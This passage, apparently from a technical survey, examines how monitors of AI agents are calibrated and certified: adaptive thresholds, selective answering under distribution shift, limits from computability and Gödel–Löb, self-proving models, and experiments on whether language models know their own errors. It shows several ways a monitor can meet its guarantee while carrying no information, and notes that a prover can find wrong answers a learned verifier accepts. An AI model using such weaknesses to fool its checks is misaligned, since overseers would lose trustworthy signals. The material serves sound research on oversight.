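However, a forecaster using this method can pass the calibration test without knowing anything about the subject, because the method uses only its own past forecasts and their outcomes. In the running example, it could settle on forecasts near 0.8 without using the task or the answer, much like the earlier monitor that gives every output the same score.

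### Adjusting the threshold during use

Most current methods for changing conditions control an error rate instead of calibration. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts a threshold after every case. In a version for selective answering, the agent delivers an answer if its score is at least λ, and the harness then updates λ:

new λ = old λ + γ(*e* − α)

Here *e* is 1 if the agent has just delivered a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it withholds an answer. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each wrong delivery raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other task lowers it by 0.0005. One wrong delivery therefore cancels out 19 other tasks, so the threshold has no net change when 5% of tasks end in a wrong delivery.

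Adding up the updates over *T* tasks gives an identity:

wrong deliveries / *T* = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (γ*T*)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 withholds everything. No more errors can occur until the threshold comes back down, so it never rises more than one step above 1. With these settings, wrong deliveries make up at most about 15% of the first 1,000 tasks and about 6% of the first 10,000.

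This result is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any sequence of tasks, even if the model changes or the agent's actions affect later tasks. It only requires someone to mark each delivered answer promptly. Oakes's theorem does not rule it out, because the result concerns one overall rate, not the accuracy at each confidence level.

The guaranteed rate is a share of all tasks, but users experience the error rate among delivered answers. Suppose the base error rate is 40% and the monitor's scores are random numbers. The threshold will settle where the agent delivers about one answer in eight. Wrong deliveries then make up 5% of all tasks, as guaranteed, but 40% of the delivered answers are wrong. As with Foster and Vohra's method, a monitor with no information can satisfy the guarantee.

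### Abrupt and gradual change in tests

Kotte tested how well a threshold set on one dataset works on another. The agents moved from finding names in news text to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to real search queries. The test covered 16 combinations of model and transfer, all with a 10% error target. Base error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect monitor would have to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet that target.

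With a fixed threshold, the error rate among delivered answers exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. In the other two, the agent withheld nearly every answer. Adaptive conformal inference also missed the target in 14 transfers at each of seven step sizes. In the two transfers where it met the target at the main step size, the agent delivered no answers.

The result for the fixed threshold is clear, but the adaptive method's result is harder to interpret because the update in Kotte's paper has the opposite sign from the one above. It lowers the threshold after an error, so the agent delivers more answers. The results suggest that the tests used this version. In one transfer to social media, a 3-billion-parameter model withheld 1% of its answers and got 53% of the rest wrong. Under the identity, raising the threshold after errors would have limited wrong deliveries to about 18% of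 the 1,287 tasks.

Correcting the sign would probably not have met the target either. Kotte points out that when wrong deliveries are held at 10% of all tasks, the error rate among delivered answers is above 10% whenever the agent abstains. If the agent delivers a quarter of its answers, 40% of those are wrong.

An adaptive threshold did better under gradual change. When Kotte split datasets by their original order, so that later articles or documents served as the new cases, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations and an adaptive threshold missed in one. In another test, Kotte made high-error examples up to three times as common. The fixed threshold's failure rate rose from 8% to 56% of configurations, while the adaptive threshold's stayed below 12%.

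These figures come from what Kotte calls the original run, and an earlier version of the software chose its thresholds differently. The reversed sign could also have helped here for the wrong reason, because when errors are rare it keeps raising the threshold until the agent delivers nothing and so commits no violations.

### When only delivered answers get marks

Kotte also tested a monitor that lets the agent deliver an answer only if its score passes a threshold whose error bound is below the target. For each threshold, the monitor computes the bound by taking the error rate among all cases so far that scored above the threshold and adding a margin. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds however often anyone checks it, by the same inequality that limits false alarms during a run.

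For a single threshold, a 10% target and a 10% failure probability, Kotte's formula requires 212 error-free cases before the monitor can release its first answer. This fits one test in which a model extracted data from 600 documents and the monitor released 388 answers (600 minus 212), all correct. On the 16 transfers, the monitor certified nothing and withheld essentially every answer, so it never exceeded the target. With a 40% target, it released 718 answers in one transfer to social media and withheld 44%, although the floor there was only about 6%.

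The monitor needs marks for withheld answers as well as delivered ones. Without them, the 212 marks would have to come from answers that users had already received, at an unknown error rate. A monitor that had stopped delivering answers would also get no more marks, so it could not detect any improvement in conditions. When Kotte restricted a similar monitor to marks on delivered answers, the monitor exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference keeps working without marks for withheld answers only because its threshold falls by a fixed amount after each one, whether or not the agent has become more reliable.

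Kotte offers a proof that this restriction makes control impossible under arbitrary change, but the proof never uses the restriction. In it, an adversary makes the first delivered answer wrong, which puts the error rate among delivered answers at 100%. The adversary can do the same to a monitor that receives every mark, because that monitor must also decide whether to deliver an answer before it receives the mark for that answer.

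Kotte's positive theorem avoids this problem by bounding a different quantity, the average expected error rate over all past cases above the threshold, including those the agent withheld. Marking withheld answers therefore lets a monitor gather evidence without exposing users to errors, but the theorem doesn't protect the next answer if conditions change just before it. Marking also takes a lot of work, because someone has to check every answer, including those that nobody will use.

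### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of tasks has changed, an engineer can calculate the new error rate without marking any new answers, by giving more weight to the old marks for the kinds of task that have become more common. The agent described earlier gets 10% of programming answers and 30% of legal answers wrong, so its base error rate is 20% when there are equal numbers of each. If legal tasks now make up 80% of the work, each old legal answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each old programming answer gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

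No mix of these two kinds of task can produce an error rate above 30%. If the rate has risen to 40%, something other than the mix has changed, and reweighting the two groups will give the wrong answer. The engineer has no direct way to notice this without new marks.

Weighting also reduces the amount of evidence. By a common measure, a weighted sample is equivalent to (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² equally weighted cases, where *w* is the weight of each case. In the example, 1,000 old cases are equivalent to about 735. If 99% of the new tasks belong to a kind that made up 1% of the old ones, 1,000 old cases are equivalent to about 10.

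Real prompts don't come with two neat labels, so the weights have to be estimated. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each old and new prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A classifier learns to tell old prompts from new ones.
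3. Old prompts that the classifier takes for new ones get higher weights.
4. The engineer uses the weighted cases to set a conformal threshold, with an extra allowance that grows when a few cases carry most of the weight.

The method needs labeled old cases and a batch of unlabeled new prompts. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least the target minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave on old and new cases. Operators cannot measure this gap without correct answers for the new prompts, so they cannot use the theorem to guarantee a specific coverage level such as 90%.

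Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with six options. The method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with 16 models. Without weights, coverage fell below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common, but it made the sets somewhat larger and still left some pairs below 90%.

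### Refusing to certify

A monitor can meet an error target simply by withholding every answer, as in Kotte's transfers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore certify both that the agent delivers answers to at least a share β of the new tasks and that at most a share α of the delivered answers are wrong. If there is no threshold at which the data support both claims, the procedure issues no certificate. In the running example after the change, even a perfect monitor can deliver at most 63.2% of answers while meeting a 5% error target, so refusal is the only correct response if an operator requires 70%.

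The procedure uses weighted old marks to estimate the error rate and unmarked new tasks to estimate the delivered share. It needs more data when β is closer to the highest achievable share. If the gap between the two halves, both samples need to be about four times as large.

It also assumes that the agent still gives the same answers to the same inputs, so it covers a new mix of tasks but not a new model version. The weights must have a known upper limit. Liu and colleagues prove that if only this limit is known, no procedure can reliably certify every case that should be certified, however much data it has. Their practical version therefore requires the engineer to divide the inputs into groups in advance, and assumes that the weight is constant within each group.

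Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 of them when given the true weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. Neither version produced a violation, while a simpler method without a joint guarantee failed significantly in 662 settings. When they tested the procedure on a real change, from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, it issued no certificate.

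*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that choose from a fixed list of options. It certifies a separate threshold for each known regime, meaning a source of tasks with marked answers. The system assigns each new input to the regime whose past inputs it most resembles. If the input resembles none of them, or if a detector has raised an alarm about the stream of decisions, the system uses a stricter threshold. If no threshold passes certification, it withholds everything.

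The certificates cover only the known regimes. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured failures in nine changed environments, with three training runs each. With a 10% error target, the full system exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests with a small model and in 6 of 27 with a larger one. With a 5% target, it had no violations but answered 0% and 1.4% of the inputs, a result Saeed and colleagues call vacuous.

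Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds to every input gave fewer violations (3 and 2 of 27). Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after the experiments and say it needs confirmation. Sorting inputs into regimes made little difference.

A change in conditions can make the monitor's score itself unreliable. In one environment, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from each list, so every possible answer was wrong. With either model, the system withheld only about 40% of the answers and delivered the rest. An agent could face the same situation if a tool stopped returning the record the agent needed.

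After a model update, Saeed and colleagues recertify the thresholds on newly marked answers. For a 5% target and 90% confidence, this takes at least 45 marked answers above the threshold, all of them correct, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. In one training run with a 10% target, the renewed threshold for the original tasks led to a measured error rate of 11.6% with the small model and 4.7% with the larger one. The small model's result missed the target, which a 10% failure probability occasionally allows. If a provider replaces a model without telling the operator, nobody collects new marks, and the harness keeps using a threshold that no certificate covers.

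## Can a system verify its own monitor?

When a certificate lapses, the operator needs new marked answers or a new proof. It would be convenient if the agent could verify for itself that its monitor still works. The theorems from mathematical logic that people often cite to show this is impossible apply to narrower claims than the citations suggest.

### A checker for every program

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

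Rice's theorem extends this from stopping to behaviour. If some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has the property. Suppose an algorithm C could decide, for any program, whether it doubles every number. To find out whether a program P stops on an input *w*, we could write a program Q that takes a number *n*, runs P on *w*, discards the result and returns 2*n*. Q doubles every number if and only if P stops on *w*, so C would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for "every answer is correct" and for "every wrong answer gets a flag".

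The theorem applies to an algorithm that has to give the right answer for every program. It still allows proofs that a particular program is correct, such as the one about the harness loop. A sound tool avoids the contradiction by returning "undecided" for some programs.

One can also object that a language model isn't an arbitrary program. If its prompts and replies have a maximum length, the proof by enumeration described earlier could in principle settle whether a deterministic model always follows a stated rule.

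This has little practical use, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. The objection is also weaker for an agent that can write files and read them back, because its memory has no fixed limit.

A feasible proof therefore needs structure that lets one argument cover many inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives an example for small trained blocks in three language models. The blocks answer yes-or-no questions about two people from a chain of statements, and the model runs each block several times in a loop. For all 23 training runs that learned the task, the paper proves that the block answers correctly at every input size, as long as the statements contain no cycle and the block runs for the same number of loops as it does in the model. Lean checked nine of the proofs.

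The same checks rejected all five runs that had not learned the task. The block from one of these runs was right on all 3,000 random test inputs when it ran until its output settled, but with the number of loops the model uses, it was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proofs cover only what the block does with its input bits, so how well the model turns text into those bits has to be measured.

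### Whether errors are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of errors. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function *f*. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one question that it answers differently from *f*. The proof uses the same trick as Turing's:

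1. List all possible questions, and list the model's states after each stage of training.
2. Define the correct answer to question number *i* as some text other than the answer that state number *i* gives.
3. Every state is then wrong about at least one question.

If the correct answer to question *i* instead differs from the answer that every state up to number *i* gives, every state is wrong about infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating.

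This proof fixes the model first and then defines the truth to contradict it. If the truth is computable and fixed in advance, some program computes it without error. The theorem therefore rules out a training procedure that succeeds in every possible world, but not an error-free model in the actual one. Xu and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. That step requires real questions whose correct answers contradict whatever the model says. One example, though few users need it answered, is "Will you answer no to this question?" A model that may only answer yes or no will be wrong either way.

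A version of the argument that limits computing time is closer to practice. Unless P = NP, a model that runs in polynomial time cannot solve every case of Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Yet a short program can check any proposed choice of values. A task can therefore be too hard for the model but still easy to check, at least when the answer is yes.

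The theorem is about the object-level system, and a monitor can be perfect even in the world where that system fails. If every correct answer is defined to differ from the answer a finished model gives, all the model's answers are wrong, so a monitor that flags everything has no false alarms and no missed detections.

A similar construction defeats any fixed monitor, though. If the correct answers are chosen so that every answer the monitor flags is right and every answer it passes is wrong, the monitor is always wrong. The monitor fails because it has no information about which set of correct answers applies, not because of self-reference, since the construction also works against a monitor built separately from the model. A sorting checker avoids this problem because its rule defines the correct answer. Xu and colleagues likewise state that their theorem for individual models does not apply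 to models with access to external knowledge.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model fail on infinitely many inputs. They also point out that infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question number *i* with probability 1/2^*i*. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many others, but its error rate is 1/2^20, about one in a million.

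Their positive theorem states that, given enough training examples, some training method can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth and the source of questions. The examples must be drawn independently from the source the model will face, and their answers must be acceptable. The method in the proof memorizes every example and returns an empty text for any question it hasn't seen. This works because, with enough data, the model is unlikely to face an unseen question.

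The amount that counts as "enough" grows exponentially with question length, so for 1,000-token prompts the memorizer faces the same figure of 10^5,000. Suzuki and colleagues show that without further assumptions hardly any method can do better in the worst case. They present the result as a rebuttal rather than a practical method. If a deployed model makes too many errors, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it. Used as a monitor, the memorizer has the same weakness as the earlier detector that rejects every statement it has not yet seen.

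In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz uses "hallucination" in a different sense, to mean that a model's combined answer is more confident than its internal components justify. The main theorem concerns components with partial knowledge that compete to shape an answer. If they all contest a fact they have in common, no way of combining them satisfies four conditions at once: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the combination adds no unsupported confidence, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that the knowledge allows.

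Suppose two components each favour a token by odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A transformer adds their logits, which multiplies the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. This is correct if the components have independent evidence, but overconfident if they both rely on the same fact. Treating the two as a single component removes the excess without changing the output. Karpowicz acknowledges that the measured excess depends on how one divides the model, and that it can accompany a correct answer. The theorem therefore describes how a model combines its knowledge and sets no minimum error rate.

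Karpowicz also claims that, in the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that an answer is true. A program can sometimes certify that an answer follows from a stated body of evidence, as EG-VAR does with its tables. Such an answer can still be false, as the example of the altered population figure showed.

### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to formal systems with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem generalizes this. The formula □P means "the system proves P", so □P → P means that if the system proves P, then P is true. To prove its own soundness, the system would have to prove □P → P for every statement P. Löb's theorem states that the system proves □P → P only when it already proves P.

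The derivation needs three facts about such systems:

- (a) If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- (b) It proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- (c) It proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "□L → P". Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences supplies one. Now suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. By the choice of L, the system proves L → (□L → P).
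2. By (a) and (b), it proves □L → □(□L → P), and by (b) again, □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By (c), it proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □P.
4. The supposition turns this into □L → P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
6. By (a), it proves □L, and step 4 then gives P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

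Suppose an agent reasons in such a system, and its monitor approves a plan when it finds a proof in the same system that the plan is safe. The agent tries to prove in advance that every plan the monitor could approve is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that approval implies safety for a particular plan only if it can already prove that the plan is safe.

A stronger system can prove the soundness of a weaker one. *Provability Logics of Hierarchies* (2017) studies sequences of theories in which each theory proves that the one below it is sound. No theory in such a sequence proves its own soundness, so anyone relying on the sequence has to accept the soundness of some theory without proof. A system can also prove something weaker than soundness about itself. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) constructs a theory that proves each of its own inference steps correct, but not that every proof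 built from those steps is valid.

A small checker can still verify the output of a large system, because it only has to establish that one particular proof follows the rules. For instance, finding the factors of 10,403 takes some searching, but checking that 101 × 103 = 10,403 takes one multiplication, however the factors were found. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes the same division of labour in mathematics software, where a computer algebra system does a complex calculation and a proof assistant then verifies the certificate.

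Engineers can also prove that the checker's code implements its rules, because that is an ordinary statement about a program. Gödel's theorem only prevents them from using those same rules to prove that the rules never lead to a contradiction. The consistency of the logic is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the compiler and the hardware, though it is probably among the parts least likely to fail. Most properties people want from a monitor, such as never emitting an answer with a score below 0.6, don't involve the consistency of a logic.

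### Probabilities instead of proofs

A reasoner that cannot prove its own soundness might still have well-founded confidence in it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about its own probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability that a reasoner assigns to a statement as the price of a share in it. The share pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 80% means that the reasoner buys and sells shares at 80 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices while a slow process generates proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a computable algorithm meets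 this criterion.

Calibration follows from the logical induction criterion. Suppose that statements priced at 80 cents are true only 60% of the time. A trader who sells a share in each one receives 80 cents and pays out 60 on average, so the profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must eventually correct such a price. The theorem states that if the inductor infinitely often assigns a statement a probability near 80%, and the fraction of those statements that are true converges, then that fraction converges to a value near 80%.

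Among statements that a reasoner gives the same probability, the share that turn out true may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate in time. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement, but after a block of a billion true ones, the forecasts look badly calibrated. If the reasoner learns each outcome before making the next forecast, its average error goes to zero.

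The introspection theorem states, roughly, that a logical inductor learns its own current probabilities. If it assigns a statement a probability clearly between 70% and 80%, it becomes nearly certain that it does so. The theorem still holds for sentences such as "today's probability for this sentence is below 50%", which a probability of 40% would make true and one of 60% would make false. The inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge to 50%, so close to the threshold that it stays unsure which side they are on. The calibration theorem groups nearby probabilities together, so it is compatible with Oakes's result that an opponent can defeat any deterministic forecaster at each exact level.

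The self-trust theorem gives a probabilistic counterpart to the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. The reasoner assigns a statement a probability of at least about 90% on the assumption that its future self will assign it more than 90%. In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as strong trust in its own reasoning process. The trust is limited in a way that fits Gödel's theorem. If the underlying logic can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, the reasoner's probability for that consistency stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit.

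All these theorems are asymptotic and give no useful bound on when their guarantees take effect. If someone replaced a logical inductor's probabilities for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, the sequence would still meet the criterion. An operator therefore cannot use the theorems to conclude anything about the probability the inductor assigns today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also handles only statements in a formal language that proofs can settle, which excludes most of what an agent's monitor has to assess.

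### Models that prove each answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prove to an outside verifier that its answer is right. The verifier is a short program that people wrote and proved sound in advance. It serves as the monitor, and the model supplies it with evidence.

The method builds on interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover it doesn't trust. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though it can't see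 the difference.

Amit and colleagues require two properties of the verifier:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover can get every correct answer accepted.
- **Soundness:** for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*.

A model is β-self-proving if, on questions from a stated source, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. The answer is then correct with probability at least β − *s*. β is an average over the source, so it can fall when the tasks change. Soundness holds for each question, so unlike the certified error rates in the previous sections, it still holds when the tasks change or the model is updated.

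The experiment used the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to 10,000. For 1,071 and 462, a model might answer 21 and offer −3 and 7 as proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The equation shows that any common divisor of the inputs also divides 21, so none can be larger than 21. A wrong answer always fails at least one of these checks, so *s* is zero.

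They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples that contain a question, the right answer and an accepted proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, which follows, the model generates its own answers and proofs and is updated on those the verifier accepts. Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the proof. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the verifier's false alarm rate.

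| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The missed detection rate is zero in every row with proofs. Better training only reduces false alarms, so a badly trained model is less useful but no less safe. The gap between the first two columns shows that a model can be very good at a task but poor at proving its answers. The models trained with annotations also proved answers for number pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations contained, so they did more than copy the steps in their training data.

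Amit and colleagues point out that each capability currently needs its own model and its own verifier. The larger restriction is that the verifier has to be sound with respect to a formal definition of the correct answer. Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so in theory the method covers a great deal, but it doesn't cover whether a summary is misleading, because that has no such definition.

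Later work adopted the training method more than the guarantee. Amit and colleagues report that Lambert and colleagues applied the idea to full-scale language models in 2024 as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now widely used. A model trained this way gives more answers that a verifier would accept, but guaranteeing a particular answer still requires running a sound verifier on it. A verifier that compares answers with stored solutions during training cannot do this for a new question, which has no stored solution.

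Also in 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models against learned verifiers to make the models' outputs easier for people to follow. A learned verifier can evaluate text that has no formal definition of correctness, but nobody has proven it sound, so a prover may find wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

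## How well language models' confidence tracks their own errors

The statistical guarantees described earlier hold for any score, but they are of little use to an operator unless the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have measured how well language models' confidence separates them, and have also asked whether that confidence reflects information a model has about itself. A model that has learned that tax questions are hard can predict many of its own errors, but any other model that has learned this could predict them too.

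### Confidence that fits other models just as well

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for knowledge a model has of its own abilities on particular questions, beyond what all models share. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks on facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. Each model replied yes or no once per question, at the least random sampling setting.

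Suppose one model replies yes to 900 of 1,000 questions and another replies yes to 300, all of them among the 900. The models may rank the questions by difficulty in the same order and differ only in their threshold for replying yes, yet the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each reply shows whether a hidden confidence level is above or below the model's own threshold, and estimates the correlation between those hidden levels. In the example, that correlation would be close to 1.

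Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to look for a few common factors behind the correlations in confidence among all the models. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, a single factor explained about 55% of the variance in confidence, so the models largely agreed on which questions were hard. The data from the mathematics and code benchmarks violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

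A common confidence scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because models that fail the same questions should have low confidence on them. On SQuAD, a single factor also explained about 68% of the variance in performance. But the confidence and performance scales matched poorly. The correlation between a question's positions on them was 0.59 overall, and only 0.23 after excluding questions on which more than 90% of the models agreed in performance or in confidence.

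Moran and Whiting therefore compared the models in pairs. When one model answers yes to a question and the other answers no, a model with self-knowledge should do better on the questions where it is more confident than the other. Kendall's τ measures this, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and 0.072 on the MATH benchmark.

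Even these small values don't establish self-knowledge. A strong model that usually replies yes and a weak one that usually replies no will have a positive τ, although neither can tell which questions it will fail. A τ clearly above zero between models of similar accuracy would have been evidence of self-knowledge, but τ vanished for such pairs on every benchmark except MATH. Moran and Whiting also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply with its outcome. This preserves the match between a model's confidence and its own results but removes everything the models have in common. Except on MATH, τ was higher after shuffling, so nearly all the match in the real data came from shared estimates of difficulty.

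On MATH, the signal came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length, with a median τ of 0.129. The reasoning models were often solving the problem before replying. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without exercising it. An operator might be happy with a score obtained this way if they can spare the extra computation.

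They also sampled representative models 20 times per question and used the share of yes replies as a score. On SQuAD, this score predicted GPT-4o's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the average reply of all the models. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.62 and 0.75. Averaging has an advantage because it cancels some of the models' individual noise, so these figures alone don't show that a model lacks private information. The models also gave these replies before attempting each question, whereas most monitors score a finished answer.

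### Acting on confidence

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) reports a more positive result, based on models' decisions instead of their stated confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming to maximize the team's score. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

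Ackerman compared each model's choices with its earlier results on the same questions, controlling for features such as topic and length. Many of the 17 models were more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation the controls left unexplained. Choices correlated more strongly, up to nearly 0.5, with how evenly the model had spread its token probabilities over the options. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what either player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

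In a second game, the prompt said that the model's previous answer was wrong but did not show that answer. A model that could anticipate its own answer would avoid repeating it. After Ackerman allowed for changes that a neutral prompt also caused, the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the alternative explanations, such as random guessing, could account for.

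These results are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting. Ackerman controlled for visible features of the questions and, where token probabilities were available, for the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. He did not control for what other language models find difficult, so some of the correlation could come from questions that are hard for all models. A stricter test would check whether a model's choices predict its own errors better than another model's. Moran and Whiting cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour outperformed outside observers, so training may be able to create this kind of self-knowledge. Newer models also tended to do better in Ackerman's games, and none of those he tested came out after August 2025.

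### Access to internal states

Studies of introspection need to rule out the possibility that a model infers its state from the visible text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) calls access to a quantity privileged if the model can obtain it from its internal states but an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot reliably recover it. Its example is sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature. Song and colleagues then showed that the model reported a high temperature whenever it had to write a "crazy" sentence, and that a different model reading the same text guessed equally well.

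Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to influence a measurement of their own brain activity. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour and labelled each one according to the model's activations along one direction. After enough examples, the models could label new sentences and write sentences that moved the activations as requested. The models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences. They labelled less accurately along directions without a clear meaning and fell well short of an ideal observer of the activations.

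Aoki and colleagues object that a model can succeed at the writing task by continuing a visible pattern, for example by writing something kind. In their version, the model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from its activations. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On emotionally neutral sentences, the measured activation drifted upward whether the score rewarded a rise, rewarded a fall or was random. Some comparisons were statistically significant, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This is evidence that models cannot reliably control their internal states, but a model might still be able to monitor a state it cannot change.

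Concept injection tests monitoring more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. The prompt doesn't mention the concept, so an outside reader could not guess it. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that re-examines the method, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Models did best when responding as a trained assistant.

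In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

Concept injection gives better evidence than a confidence score that a model's report depends on its internal state. However, the experimenter creates the anomaly, and a false belief learned in training may cause none, so a monitor that detected every injected concept could still miss every ordinary factual error.

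*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma and Llama models in which changing the internal state that represented a belief also changed the models' reports about that belief. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence of monitoring. Such a causal effect is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because changing a belief may alter much of what a model writes, including text that isn't about the model.

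### Separating self-assessment from skill

A high AUROC can result from good self-assessment or simply from an easy task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its skill is

*d′* = *z*(share of positive sentences called positive) − *z*(share of negative sentences called positive)

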